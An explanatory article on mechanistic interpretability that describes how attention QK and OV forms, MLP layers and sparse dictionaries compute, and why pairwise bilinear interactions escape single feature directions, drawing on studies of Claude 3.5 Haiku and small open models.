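# How to describe what attention and weight matrices compute when no feature direction captures it

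## What do the weights of a language model do?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from a trained network's internals, how it produces its output. Most of this research has described activations, the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular text. A smaller and newer body of work describes the weights themselves. To follow either kind of research, a reader needs to know what the weights multiply and in what order.

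In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 67 million weights and studied how it continues "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. After "The prince lost", it gives "his" a probability of 0.512. To do this, it has to combine information from two words. "Lost" is a verb that a possessive often follows, and "princess" or "prince" indicates the gender.

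### Tokens and the residual stream

The model is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Before it runs, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, in this case of 50,277 tokens. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so a word can be split differently depending on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) examines models in which "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Every word in the princess sentence is a single token.

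An embedding matrix then gives each token a column vector x, here a list of 768 numbers. The vectors pass through four layers, and each layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a matrix's output. Models also rescale the vector before each reading, but these formulas leave that step out. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "lost" into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers are converted into probabilities for the next token.

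Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. A matrix in the fourth layer can therefore read something that the first layer wrote and that no layer in between has changed. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a crowded communication channel, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions.

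### Attention: where to look and what to carry

Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information from one token position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, six of them in the small model. Each head uses one set of weights to score the tokens it could draw on and another to determine what it copies from them.

Take a head at the position of "lost". It can draw on "The", "princess" and "lost" itself, but never on later tokens. Write x_q for the vector at the current position and x_k for the vector at a position it might draw on. The head multiplies x_q by a matrix W_Q to get a query, multiplies x_k by a matrix W_K to get a key, and takes the dot product of the two. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the attention score is

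s_qk = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) = x_q^T W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K.

An expression of this shape is a bilinear form, meaning a function of two vectors that is linear in each when the other is held fixed. It multiplies every entry of x_q by every entry of x_k and sums the products, each weighted by a coefficient in W_QK. The matrix W_QK is the head's QK form. In the small model it is 768 by 768, but queries and keys have only 128 entries, so its rank is at most 128 and the head can compare tokens in only a small part of the space.

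A function called softmax turns the scores into shares. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

A_qk = exp(s_qk) / Σ_j exp(s_qj)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores at "lost" are 0 for "The", 2 for "princess" and 1 for "lost". The shares are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to one. Adding another token with a score of 3 would cut the share of "princess" to 0.24, even though the score of "princess" would still be 2. The shares depend only on the differences between scores. Practitioners often call these shares "attention weights", which is confusing because they change with every text, so they are activations.

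What the head copies depends on two more matrices. W_V extracts a value from the vector at each position, and W_O writes the result into the residual stream at the current one. Their product, W_OV = W_O W_V, is the OV map, and the head's output at position q is

h_q = Σ_k A_qk W_OV x_k.

With the invented shares above, the head adds 0.67 times W_OV x_princess to the stream at "lost", plus smaller amounts from the other two tokens.

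In the real model, the strongest contribution to "her" that Bushnaq and colleagues traced follows such a route. The MLP in the first layer responds to "princess" and writes a signal at that position. Attention in the last layer then carries what they call "femaleness" forward to "lost". When they removed the part of the attention output that delivers it, the model's top prediction changed to "his". This specific content comes through the OV side, while the QK side, which does the scoring, is unrelated to princesses or gender. The parts of the query and key matrices involved are active on almost every token, and together they fetch information from the previous token. The score can favour a neighbour because this model, like most current ones, uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

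"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), by Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced this way of dividing a head and the terms QK and OV. Programmers normally keep the four matrices separate because the model runs much faster that way. Multiplying them in pairs gives the same outputs and makes it clear that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it takes from them. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every head's shares, then run again with those shares frozen. In a transformer without MLP layers, the kind the paper studied, the second run's scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the shares.

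The same separation explains a kind of mistake these models make. A one-layer model of this kind might use a head to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK form depends only on "keep" and the word "in" or "at", and the OV map depends only on "keep" and the word to predict. Because neither depends on all three words, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors when they read the weights of their trained models.

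### The MLP layer and its gated version

The MLP layer works on each position separately. In its plain form it has two matrices with a nonlinear function g between them:

MLP(x) = W_down g(W_up x)

Each row of W_up computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The layer then applies the function g to each sum, which gives the activation of one neuron. A common choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The small model uses a smoother relative called GELU and has 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron adds its matching column of W_down to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Without g, the two matrices would multiply out to a single linear map, so g is what allows the layer to respond to some inputs and ignore others.

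The MLP in the third layer makes the second-strongest contribution that Bushnaq and colleagues traced at "lost". It responds to the verb and raises the probability of pronouns, including "her". Many weaker contributions add to these two.

Each layer of this model has six weight matrices: the query, key, value and output matrices (each stacked across the heads), W_up and W_down. The four layers have 24 of these matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. Most of the remaining weights are in the embedding table.

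Larger models have mostly moved to a gated MLP. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of recent model designs last updated in April 2026, describes a gated version called SwiGLU as having replaced functions such as GELU. A gate is a signal that multiplies another signal and so sets how much of it passes. In SwiGLU the layer takes two linear readings of the same input, puts one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies them entry by entry (⊙):

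MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive. Suppose the W_up reading for one neuron is 3. If the gate reading is −5, the product SiLU(−5) × 3 is about −0.1. If the gate reading is 4, the product is nearly 12. The neuron's output therefore depends on two properties of the input together and can't be predicted from the W_up reading alone.

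Transformers adopted gated layers because they improved performance. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested several of them in the same model. A gated layer needs three matrices where a plain one needs two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. After full training, the prediction error on held-out text (measured as log-perplexity) was 1.677 with a plain ReLU layer and 1.636 with a gated SwiGLU layer. Even a bilinear layer, which has no nonlinearity in the gate, reached 1.648. The paper does not explain why gated layers do better.

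### Feature directions and sparse dictionaries

The 768 numbers in a residual stream vector mean little individually, so researchers look for feature directions, which are directions in activation space along which an activation's size tracks one property of the input. The best-known example is from word embeddings. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. On this view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. The vector at "princess", for example, might have large "female" and "royal" components.

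A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A language model presumably keeps track of far more than 768 properties. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can arise in a small network that had to compress 20 artificial features into five dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, an active feature also registers faintly along neighbouring directions, as if other features were weakly active. The overlap also produces interference in the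 weights, which means apparent but useless connections between features.

Superposition means that nobody can read the features off the individual neurons, so researchers train a second, smaller network to find them. The result is a sparse dictionary, a learned set of feature directions of which only a few are active at once. One main kind is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector x and rebuilds it as

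x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

where b is a constant vector, the d_i are the feature directions and most of the strengths f_i(x) are zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such autoencoders on an MLP layer with 512 neurons and obtained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The other main kind is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained to imitate what an MLP layer does, from its input to its output. Each transcoder feature has one direction that detects it in the layer's input and another that it contributes to the output. What a researcher gets from either kind is a long list of features, with a record of which texts make each one active. One transcoder feature, for instance, responds most to the fragments "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", the endings of Polish surnames.

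### What is present, and what will be done with it

A description of activations lists what is present in the network at one moment. For example, at "lost", after the last attention layer, a verb and something female are present. A description of weights gives the rule for what the network will do with such things whenever they occur. *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the princess study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, mentions the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The weights may encode that fact all the time, even while the model processes a text about princesses, but the activations need not reflect it until it is relevant to a text.

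Sparse dictionaries belong mainly to the first kind of description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the point that they break down the activations going into and out of a network's mechanisms, and that getting from there to the mechanisms takes further work. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of what can go missing. A researcher might find, on one text, that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature. That leaves open whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires with no such effect. With transcoders on the MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token splits into two factors:

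contribution = (strength of the earlier feature) × (direction it writes · direction the later feature detects)

The strength changes from text to text, but the dot product is fixed because it comes from the transcoders' trained weights.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of how strongly each internal part of a model influenced others on one input. They froze the attention shares at the values the model had produced, so the graphs show the information that passes between tokens, "but not why the model moved that information". Such a graph of the princess sentence could show a female signal arriving at "lost" from "princess". The QK form, which scores the two tokens as a pair, would explain why the signal came from that token.

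## When does no feature direction capture a computation?

Suppose an attention head has to attend from each token to earlier tokens of the same colour, in texts where every token is either red or blue. The residual stream has a feature direction for each colour, so the colour of any one token is easy to read. If the head's score could be assembled from what those directions show about each token separately, there would be functions f and g such that

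match(q, k) = f(q) + g(k).

Here q is the colour of the current token, k is the colour of a token it might draw on, and match is 1 for equal colours and 0 otherwise. Adding up the two matching pairs gives

match(red, red) + match(blue, blue) = f(red) + g(red) + f(blue) + g(blue) = match(red, blue) + match(blue, red).

The left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no such f and g exist. Even if f summed a thousand feature directions, or ran a neural network on the current token, the two sides would still contain the same four terms. The same argument works for scores other than 1 and 0. An additive score makes the two sides equal, but the left side has to be larger if red tokens score higher with red and blue tokens score higher with blue, by any margin.

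Softmax leaves an additive score with even less to work with. The attention shares become

A_qk = exp(f(q) + g(k)) / Σ_j exp(f(q) + g(j)) = exp(g(k)) / Σ_j exp(g(j)).

The term f(q) cancels, so the head ranks the keys in the same order for every query. Such a head could favour red tokens, but it would do so whether the query came from a red token or a blue one. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) applies the same cancellation to models that add a constant vector to every key. This vector shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the attention weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) lists these constants among the parameters that a model never needs.

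Multiplication solves the problem at once. Write red as the vector (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). Then x_q^T x_k is 1 for equal colours and 0 for different ones. In a larger residual stream, where r and b are unit feature directions for the two colours at right angles to each other, the QK form that does the job is

W_QK = r r^T + b b^T.

Replacing it with r b^T + b r^T gives a head that attends to tokens of the opposite colour. Both heads read the same two feature directions and differ only in how the matrix pairs them, so you can't distinguish the heads by listing the directions.

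O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, gives a general way to isolate this paired part. Let s(x_q, x_k) be any score that is linear in each token's vector apart from constant terms. It splits in exactly one way into a part that depends on x_q alone, a part that depends on x_k alone, a constant and a bilinear part B:

B(x_q, x_k) = [s(x_q, x_k) + s(0, 0)] − [s(x_q, 0) + s(0, x_k)].

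This is the same comparison of four pairs as in the colour proof, with the zero vector in place of the second colour. If B is zero everywhere, the score is additive.

A common way to measure what matters to a model is to replace one part of the input and record how the output changes. This can fail badly when the model checks whether two tokens match. Suppose the score is 1 if the tokens have the same colour and 0 otherwise, and each token is independently one of two equally likely colours. The average score is ½, and learning one token's colour doesn't change it, so each token alone appears to have no effect. The rise from ½ to 1 on a matching pair is due entirely to the interaction between the tokens. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris) defines interaction in this way for any function of several inputs, and warns that a researcher who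 doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero.

Attention is well suited to relations between two tokens. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* that a single small attention head, with ordinary token-by-token processing before and after it, can take a list of numbers and mark each one that sums with another to a multiple of a fixed number M. They also proved that when the task requires three numbers to sum to a multiple of M, a single attention layer needs a number of heads or a head size that grows polynomially with the length of the list.

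### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Trained models contain heads that compare two tokens in this way. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" when "red" replaces "yellow" in the question. The researchers found no clear evidence that it works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected it to.

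Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Each feature was active on only one of the two prompts, yet both received strong inputs from the token "banana", largely from generic features for nouns. Those inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain the opposite results.

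The attention heads carrying the signal did differ, with "concordance heads" carrying it in the yellow case and "discordance heads" in the red case. To find out why, the researchers broke each head's attention score into products of one query feature and one key feature. The product of the query feature "yellow" and the key feature "banana" raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads. The product of "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

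These signs involve only one noun, so they don't yet satisfy the colour proof, which needs two queries and two keys. The steering test gives stronger evidence. At the position of "yellow", the researchers changed the query-side input to both sets of heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. If the score were additive, changing the query would alter only f(q), which softmax cancels, so attention would have stayed the same. Instead, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths.

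Scaling up the output of even one of these heads was enough to flip an answer, though turning "No" into "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest this may be because several concordance heads each check one aspect of a statement, and every check must pass for the model to accept it, whereas a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

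The same heads also help with arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when the 5 is replaced with 6. At "23", the query is a feature for numbers separated by intervals of five, and the key comes from the second number in the sum. Pairing this feature with 5 raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score, while pairing it with 6 does the opposite. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum, 23 or 24, and then compares it with 23. The use of the same heads for both fruit and sums suggests a fairly general test for agreement, but two kinds of question are weak evidence for how general it is.

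Other groups have also found attention that depends on pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined how a model gets from "large" to its opposite, "small". Five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the traced influence, and features for both "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compared queries and keys that share a property with ones that don't. The study used the difference to find a small set of directions for queries and another for keys, then tested these directions by intervening on them.

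Kamath and colleagues also noticed the pattern in the weights, without a sparse dictionary. An eigenvector of W_QK is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, so W_QK v = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If two tokens both carry v, their score is λ|v|². A positive eigenvalue therefore makes a head attend to tokens that share the direction, and a negative one makes it avoid them. The eigenvalues skewed positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The colour heads show the same contrast. Both nonzero eigenvalues of the same-colour matrix are 1, while in the opposite-colour matrix the direction r − b, which distinguishes red from blue, has the eigenvalue −1.

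When a vector is scored against itself, only the symmetric part of the matrix, (W_QK + W_QK^T)/2, affects the result. O'Desky examined this part in 9,512 heads from fourteen open models and found that each had exactly as many positive as negative eigenvalues. The balance follows from the way heads build W_QK out of two smaller matrices. Exceptions such as the same-colour matrix need a special relation between the two, for instance that they are identical. Counting signs in the symmetric part therefore can't show what a head does, because its positive and negative eigenvalues can differ only in size. By size, about 57% of the heads leaned positive and 14% negative, with the rest close to balanced. A positive lean is thus too common to identify a concordance head by itself, while a negative lean is more distinctive.

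### Distance and gates

The colour proof covers relations that have nothing to do with meaning. Take the rule "attend to the token one position back". Token 7 must prefer token 6, and token 8 must prefer token 7, so this is a match between positions, and no additive score can produce it. A preference for recent tokens in general is different. A scheme called ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score:

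−μ(q − k) = −μq + μk.

Here q and k are the two positions and μ is a fixed positive number. The first term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and the remaining term ranks keys by recency in the same way for every query. Rotary position encoding can pick out particular distances because it gives each distance its own bilinear form. A positional kernel describes the result for a fixed pair of contents.

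A gate also fails the additive test. If a signal and a gate can each be 0 or 1, their product is 1 when both are 1 and 0 in the other three cases. If the product were additive, its values when both are 1 and when both are 0 would have the same sum as its values in the two mixed cases, but the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. MacLeod and colleagues point out that in the product x × y, replacing x has no effect when y is 0. A researcher who tests a signal only on texts where its gate is 0 will therefore conclude that the signal is unimportant.

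### Counting characters to the end of a line

For some quantities, a single direction tracks the value well, but the model needs more than that direction to compute with it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Haiku isn't given the number of characters in each token, but it has to track its position in the line, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

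After layer 1 (the second layer), a single direction in the residual stream accurately predicts the number of characters since the last line break (R² = 0.985). But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next at roughly 45 to 65. A second curve, stored at the newline tokens, represents the line width.

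To detect that a line is nearly full, a head has to compare the count i at the current token with the line width k at an earlier newline. If each number were stored only as a length along one direction, the bilinear form could only multiply them, giving a score such as i × k. At a count of 42, a width of 150 would then score higher than a width of 50, and the head could not pick out the widths just above 42.

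A curve makes the comparison possible. In the simplest version, each number n is a point on a circle, (cos ωn, sin ωn), where ω is small enough that the numbers don't go all the way round. Suppose the QK form rotates the count by an angle ωε before taking the dot product with the width. The score is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when k = i + ε. With ε = 5, a count of 45 best matches a width of 50, and a count of 95 best matches a width of 100. Haiku's curves wind through more dimensions than a circle, which lets the model distinguish neighbouring counts more sharply, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. They call them boundary heads. Each one turns the count curve until it lines up with the width curve at a small offset, so the head attends to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

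The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Their combined output separates these cases. Interventions support this account. Within the six dimensions alone, replacing the activations for one count with the averages for another changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

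The last step is additive. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented at the same token, in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Whether the word fits depends on the first number minus the second, and one direction can capture that difference. In real text, this direction ranked a random case that needed a line break above a random case that didn't about 91% of the time. A single direction can therefore be enough to tell which of two numbers is larger, but checking whether they are equal, or differ by a set amount, requires a product.

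The boundary heads can also be described feature by feature. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed them because a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 interacted strongly with one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. A full table of such pairs would be correct, but it would break one rotation into many entries. They call this a "complexity tax".

The evidence from other models is mixed. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found ordered curves for the character count in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families and a weaker signal in GPT-2, but it did not test for boundary heads. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* studied bracket depth, indentation, position in tables and the size of numbers in three models. It found simple curves for quantities the model could compute from the tokens themselves, and more complicated or incoherent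 shapes when the model had to combine information from several positions. In Qwen3-4B, the heads for indentation twisted the curves 4 to 10 times as strongly as those in the two Gemma models and mostly kept the levels in order, but the heads for number size did not preserve the order.

### When the result becomes a feature

A feature direction can still capture the result of a head's comparison between two tokens, because the head writes its output into the residual stream. In the banana case, a sparse dictionary finds features for "plausible properties" and "discordant statements". The boundary heads activate features for an approaching line end. Someone who only wants to know whether the model represents a statement as false can read the feature and ignore W_QK.

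That may be enough for monitoring, but some heads leave no such record. When attention moves "femaleness" from "princess" to "lost", the output at "lost" represents femaleness but doesn't indicate that it came from the previous position, even though that relation determined the attention.

Even when the result of a computation becomes a feature, the feature's activation doesn't show which combination of inputs caused it. The inputs from "banana" were too similar in the two prompts to explain why one feature became active rather than the other. A researcher could collect texts that activate a feature and guess the rule from them, but the guess could fail on texts unlike those collected.

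Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a failure of this kind in four small open models that judged solutions to arithmetic word problems. Certain heads in the middle layers, which they call consistency heads, attend strongly when the digits of the calculated result match those of the final answer. A solution that states "5 + 8 = 16" and concludes that Jane has 16 apples passes this check. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly judged about 60% of test pairs, each containing a sound solution and one with a single wrong number. Its accuracy fell to 12% when the wrong number appeared in both the calculated result and the final answer.

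All four models could complete the sums correctly every time, but the correct result appeared in higher layers, after the check had run. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied Qwen's activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, they reported an improvement of around 81% on the prompts with the repeated error. A "valid solution" feature that depended on the consistency heads would presumably be wrongly active for Jane's 16 apples, a mistake that someone who knows the heads compare digits could predict.

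Studying the heads also showed Gurnee and colleagues how to disrupt the model's line breaks. Some of the heads used for counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one. On a wider range of text, they sometimes attended instead to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to code. The researchers inserted "@@" into an ordinary prose prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few with a large effect looked like code or delimiters.

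Both groups watched where particular heads attended, hypothesised what the heads were comparing, and then tested the model on inputs where that comparison should mislead it. Neither group derived the model's failure from a weight matrix alone. Behavioural tests could have found the same errors by luck, but the researchers knew which inputs to try because they knew what the heads were comparing.

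## Which pairs of features make a head attend?

To find out what made the concordance heads attend, Kamath and colleagues used a method they call QK attribution, which breaks each attention score into products of one query feature and one key feature. Given a dictionary of features, the method accounts exactly for the score, but not for the resulting share of attention.

### Multiplying out the score

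The method starts from the dictionary's description of the two residual stream vectors:

x_q = Σ_i f_i(x_q) d_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j f_j(x_k) d_j + b + e_k

The symbols are those of the sparse autoencoder, plus an error e for whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. Putting both lines into the QK form and multiplying out gives

x_q^T W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x_q) f_j(x_k) (d_i^T W_QK d_j) + (terms containing b or e).

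Kamath and colleagues first replace the rescaling step with a linear one for the given text. They then list the terms by size.

In each feature-pair term, only the weight d_i^T W_QK d_j stays the same from text to text. In an invented example, "name expected" and "aunt" are active on the current token with strengths 2 and 1, and "name" and "aunt's name" are active on an earlier token, "Sally", with strengths 1 and 3. The weight is 1.5 for "name expected" with "name", 1 for "aunt" with "aunt's name", and 0 for the other two pairs.

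| | "name" (1) | "aunt's name" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| "name expected" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| "aunt" (1) | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |

The score of 6 is the sum of two terms of 3. The interaction has rank two, meaning the head makes two separate comparisons and adds the results. A head that compared only one reading of the current token with one reading of the earlier token could not produce this table. Each of its weights would be a product u_i v_j, so the two matched weights and the two crossed weights would both multiply to u_1 u_2 v_1 v_2. Here the matched weights multiply to 1.5 and the crossed weights to 0.

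Real lists are much longer. If 200 features are active on each token, one head has 40,000 pair terms for a single pair of tokens, and a researcher reads only the top of the list.

The terms containing b also matter. A term that pairs the query-side constant with a key feature makes the head attend more to tokens with that feature, whatever the current token is. This is the g(k) of the colour proof. Apart from the effect of rescaling, a term that pairs a query feature with the key-side constant is part of f(q), which softmax cancels. The terms containing an error vector have no label, so if they dominate the list, the method has explained very little.

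### Which heads carried the signal

A list of pairs is useful only for a head that contributed to the answer. To find those heads, Kamath and colleagues go back to the attribution graph and compute a head loading for each of its edges, the amount of the edge that each head is responsible for. If feature s at the earlier token influences feature t at the current one, the loading of head h is

f_s f_t (d_t^T W_OV d_s) A_qk,

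with the OV map and the attention share taken from head h. A head that attends strongly to "Sally" can still have a loading near zero, because its OV map may write nothing in the direction of t.

The transcoder graphs described earlier make this sum unmanageable. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and in each layer between them the signal can pass through any one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With six heads per layer, as in the small model that completes "The princess lost", there are 7³ = 343 routes through three layers. With 32 heads per layer, there are 33¹⁰ routes through ten layers, or more than 10¹⁵, even without counting the choice of tokens along the way.

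Kamath and colleagues insert dictionary features at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and can't contain a chain of heads, though several heads in that layer may still share the edge. They tried three ways of inserting features and settled on a separate sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer. Of the other two, one inserted features only at the attention layers' outputs and the other replaced those layers outright. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph. However, attributions through the MLP layers are not linear with residual stream autoencoders, as they are with transcoders, so what a researcher learns from one prompt may hold only for that prompt.

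### Four prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which the model predicts B after a second A because A B appeared earlier in the text. The older kind of attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which shows only that the model attended to "Sally" and repeated it.

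QK attributions explain in two steps why the heads attend where they do. At "Sally", certain heads attend to the previous word because a query feature for first names interacts with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads copy to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Their scores are higher for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

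To test this, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' QK forms, so the word remained available to the rest of the model. Induction disappeared, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

Kamath and colleagues suspect that so many heads needed steering because, when one head stops attending, a head in a later layer starts to attend in its place. In support of this, when they held the attention of all the unsteered heads fixed, steering fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect. An experimenter who removed a single head and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the head had played no part.

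With a longer name, two interactions occur in the same heads. After "Aunt Mary Sue" has appeared once, the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query feature "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles interacts with its counterpart on the other token. The crossed pairs contribute little. The invented table has the same pattern, which implies a rank of at least two. Kamath and colleagues call even this a "dramatic oversimplification", since other pairs also contribute, including the query-side constant with generic name features. Their steering experiment was on "Aunt Sally", so only the attributions support the claim that the two interactions are independent.

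The model completes the French prompt "Le contraire de "petit" est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("big"). A limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" features to "large" features. Reducing the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict near-synonyms of "petit" such as "peu" and "faible". Reducing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These heads thus depend on "opposite" features at the current token to produce the antonym, and the "adjective" features help mark the word to be reversed.

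In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The heads that carry the label "B" to the end of the prompt respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of their score comes from the query-side constant, so they always favour correct answers, and they do so more strongly when features on the current token indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also strengthened it on those of A or C. This steering changed the model's answer.

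This leaves open how the model marks 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for the end of the war in the question and for 1945 in that context, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the computation further. Like the induction case, this one also leaves out position. If a text mentions several people with titles, each name should attend to its own title, the nearest one, and a list of content features can't explain how it does so.

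### A high score is not yet a large share

QK attribution explains a score, but the model uses the share of attention that softmax computes from all the scores. If the invented example also includes a second name, "Bob", with "name" at strength 1 and "aunt's name" at 0, then "Sally" scores 6 and "Bob" scores 3, so their shares are 0.95 and 0.05. Removing the "name" term lowers the scores to 3 and 0 but leaves the shares unchanged. Removing the "aunt" term instead gives both tokens a score of 3 and a share of one half. The two terms contribute equally to the score for "Sally", but only the "aunt" term makes the head attend more to "Sally" than to "Bob".

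Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions for the competing tokens, including negative ones, but they had no automatic way to find those that matter. A head may also attend to one kind of token if the text contains it and to another kind otherwise. It can do this by scoring the first kind higher, and an analysis of a single pair of tokens would not reveal this behavior.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for the competition between tokens for a head's attention. Their method, ACC++, splits the residual stream without a sparse dictionary, first by which earlier head or MLP layer wrote each part, then along the directions that the head's QK form reads. It estimates how much each piece affects the share of attention after softmax. It then removes the pieces one by one, starting with the most influential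 and recomputing the share each time, until the share falls below a threshold. The method also folds rotary position encoding and bias terms into the token vectors, so it needs only one matrix per head.

The new method's graphs are much smaller than those of its predecessor, which used a linear substitute for softmax. On a task in which the model must name the recipient of an action, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small. The new method also defines its pieces more finely, so the reduction can't all be attributed to its treatment of softmax. Because the method doesn't use a dictionary, the pieces have no existing labels, and a language model has to propose them from examples. 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had a meaningful description, according to a test that only separates signal from noise.

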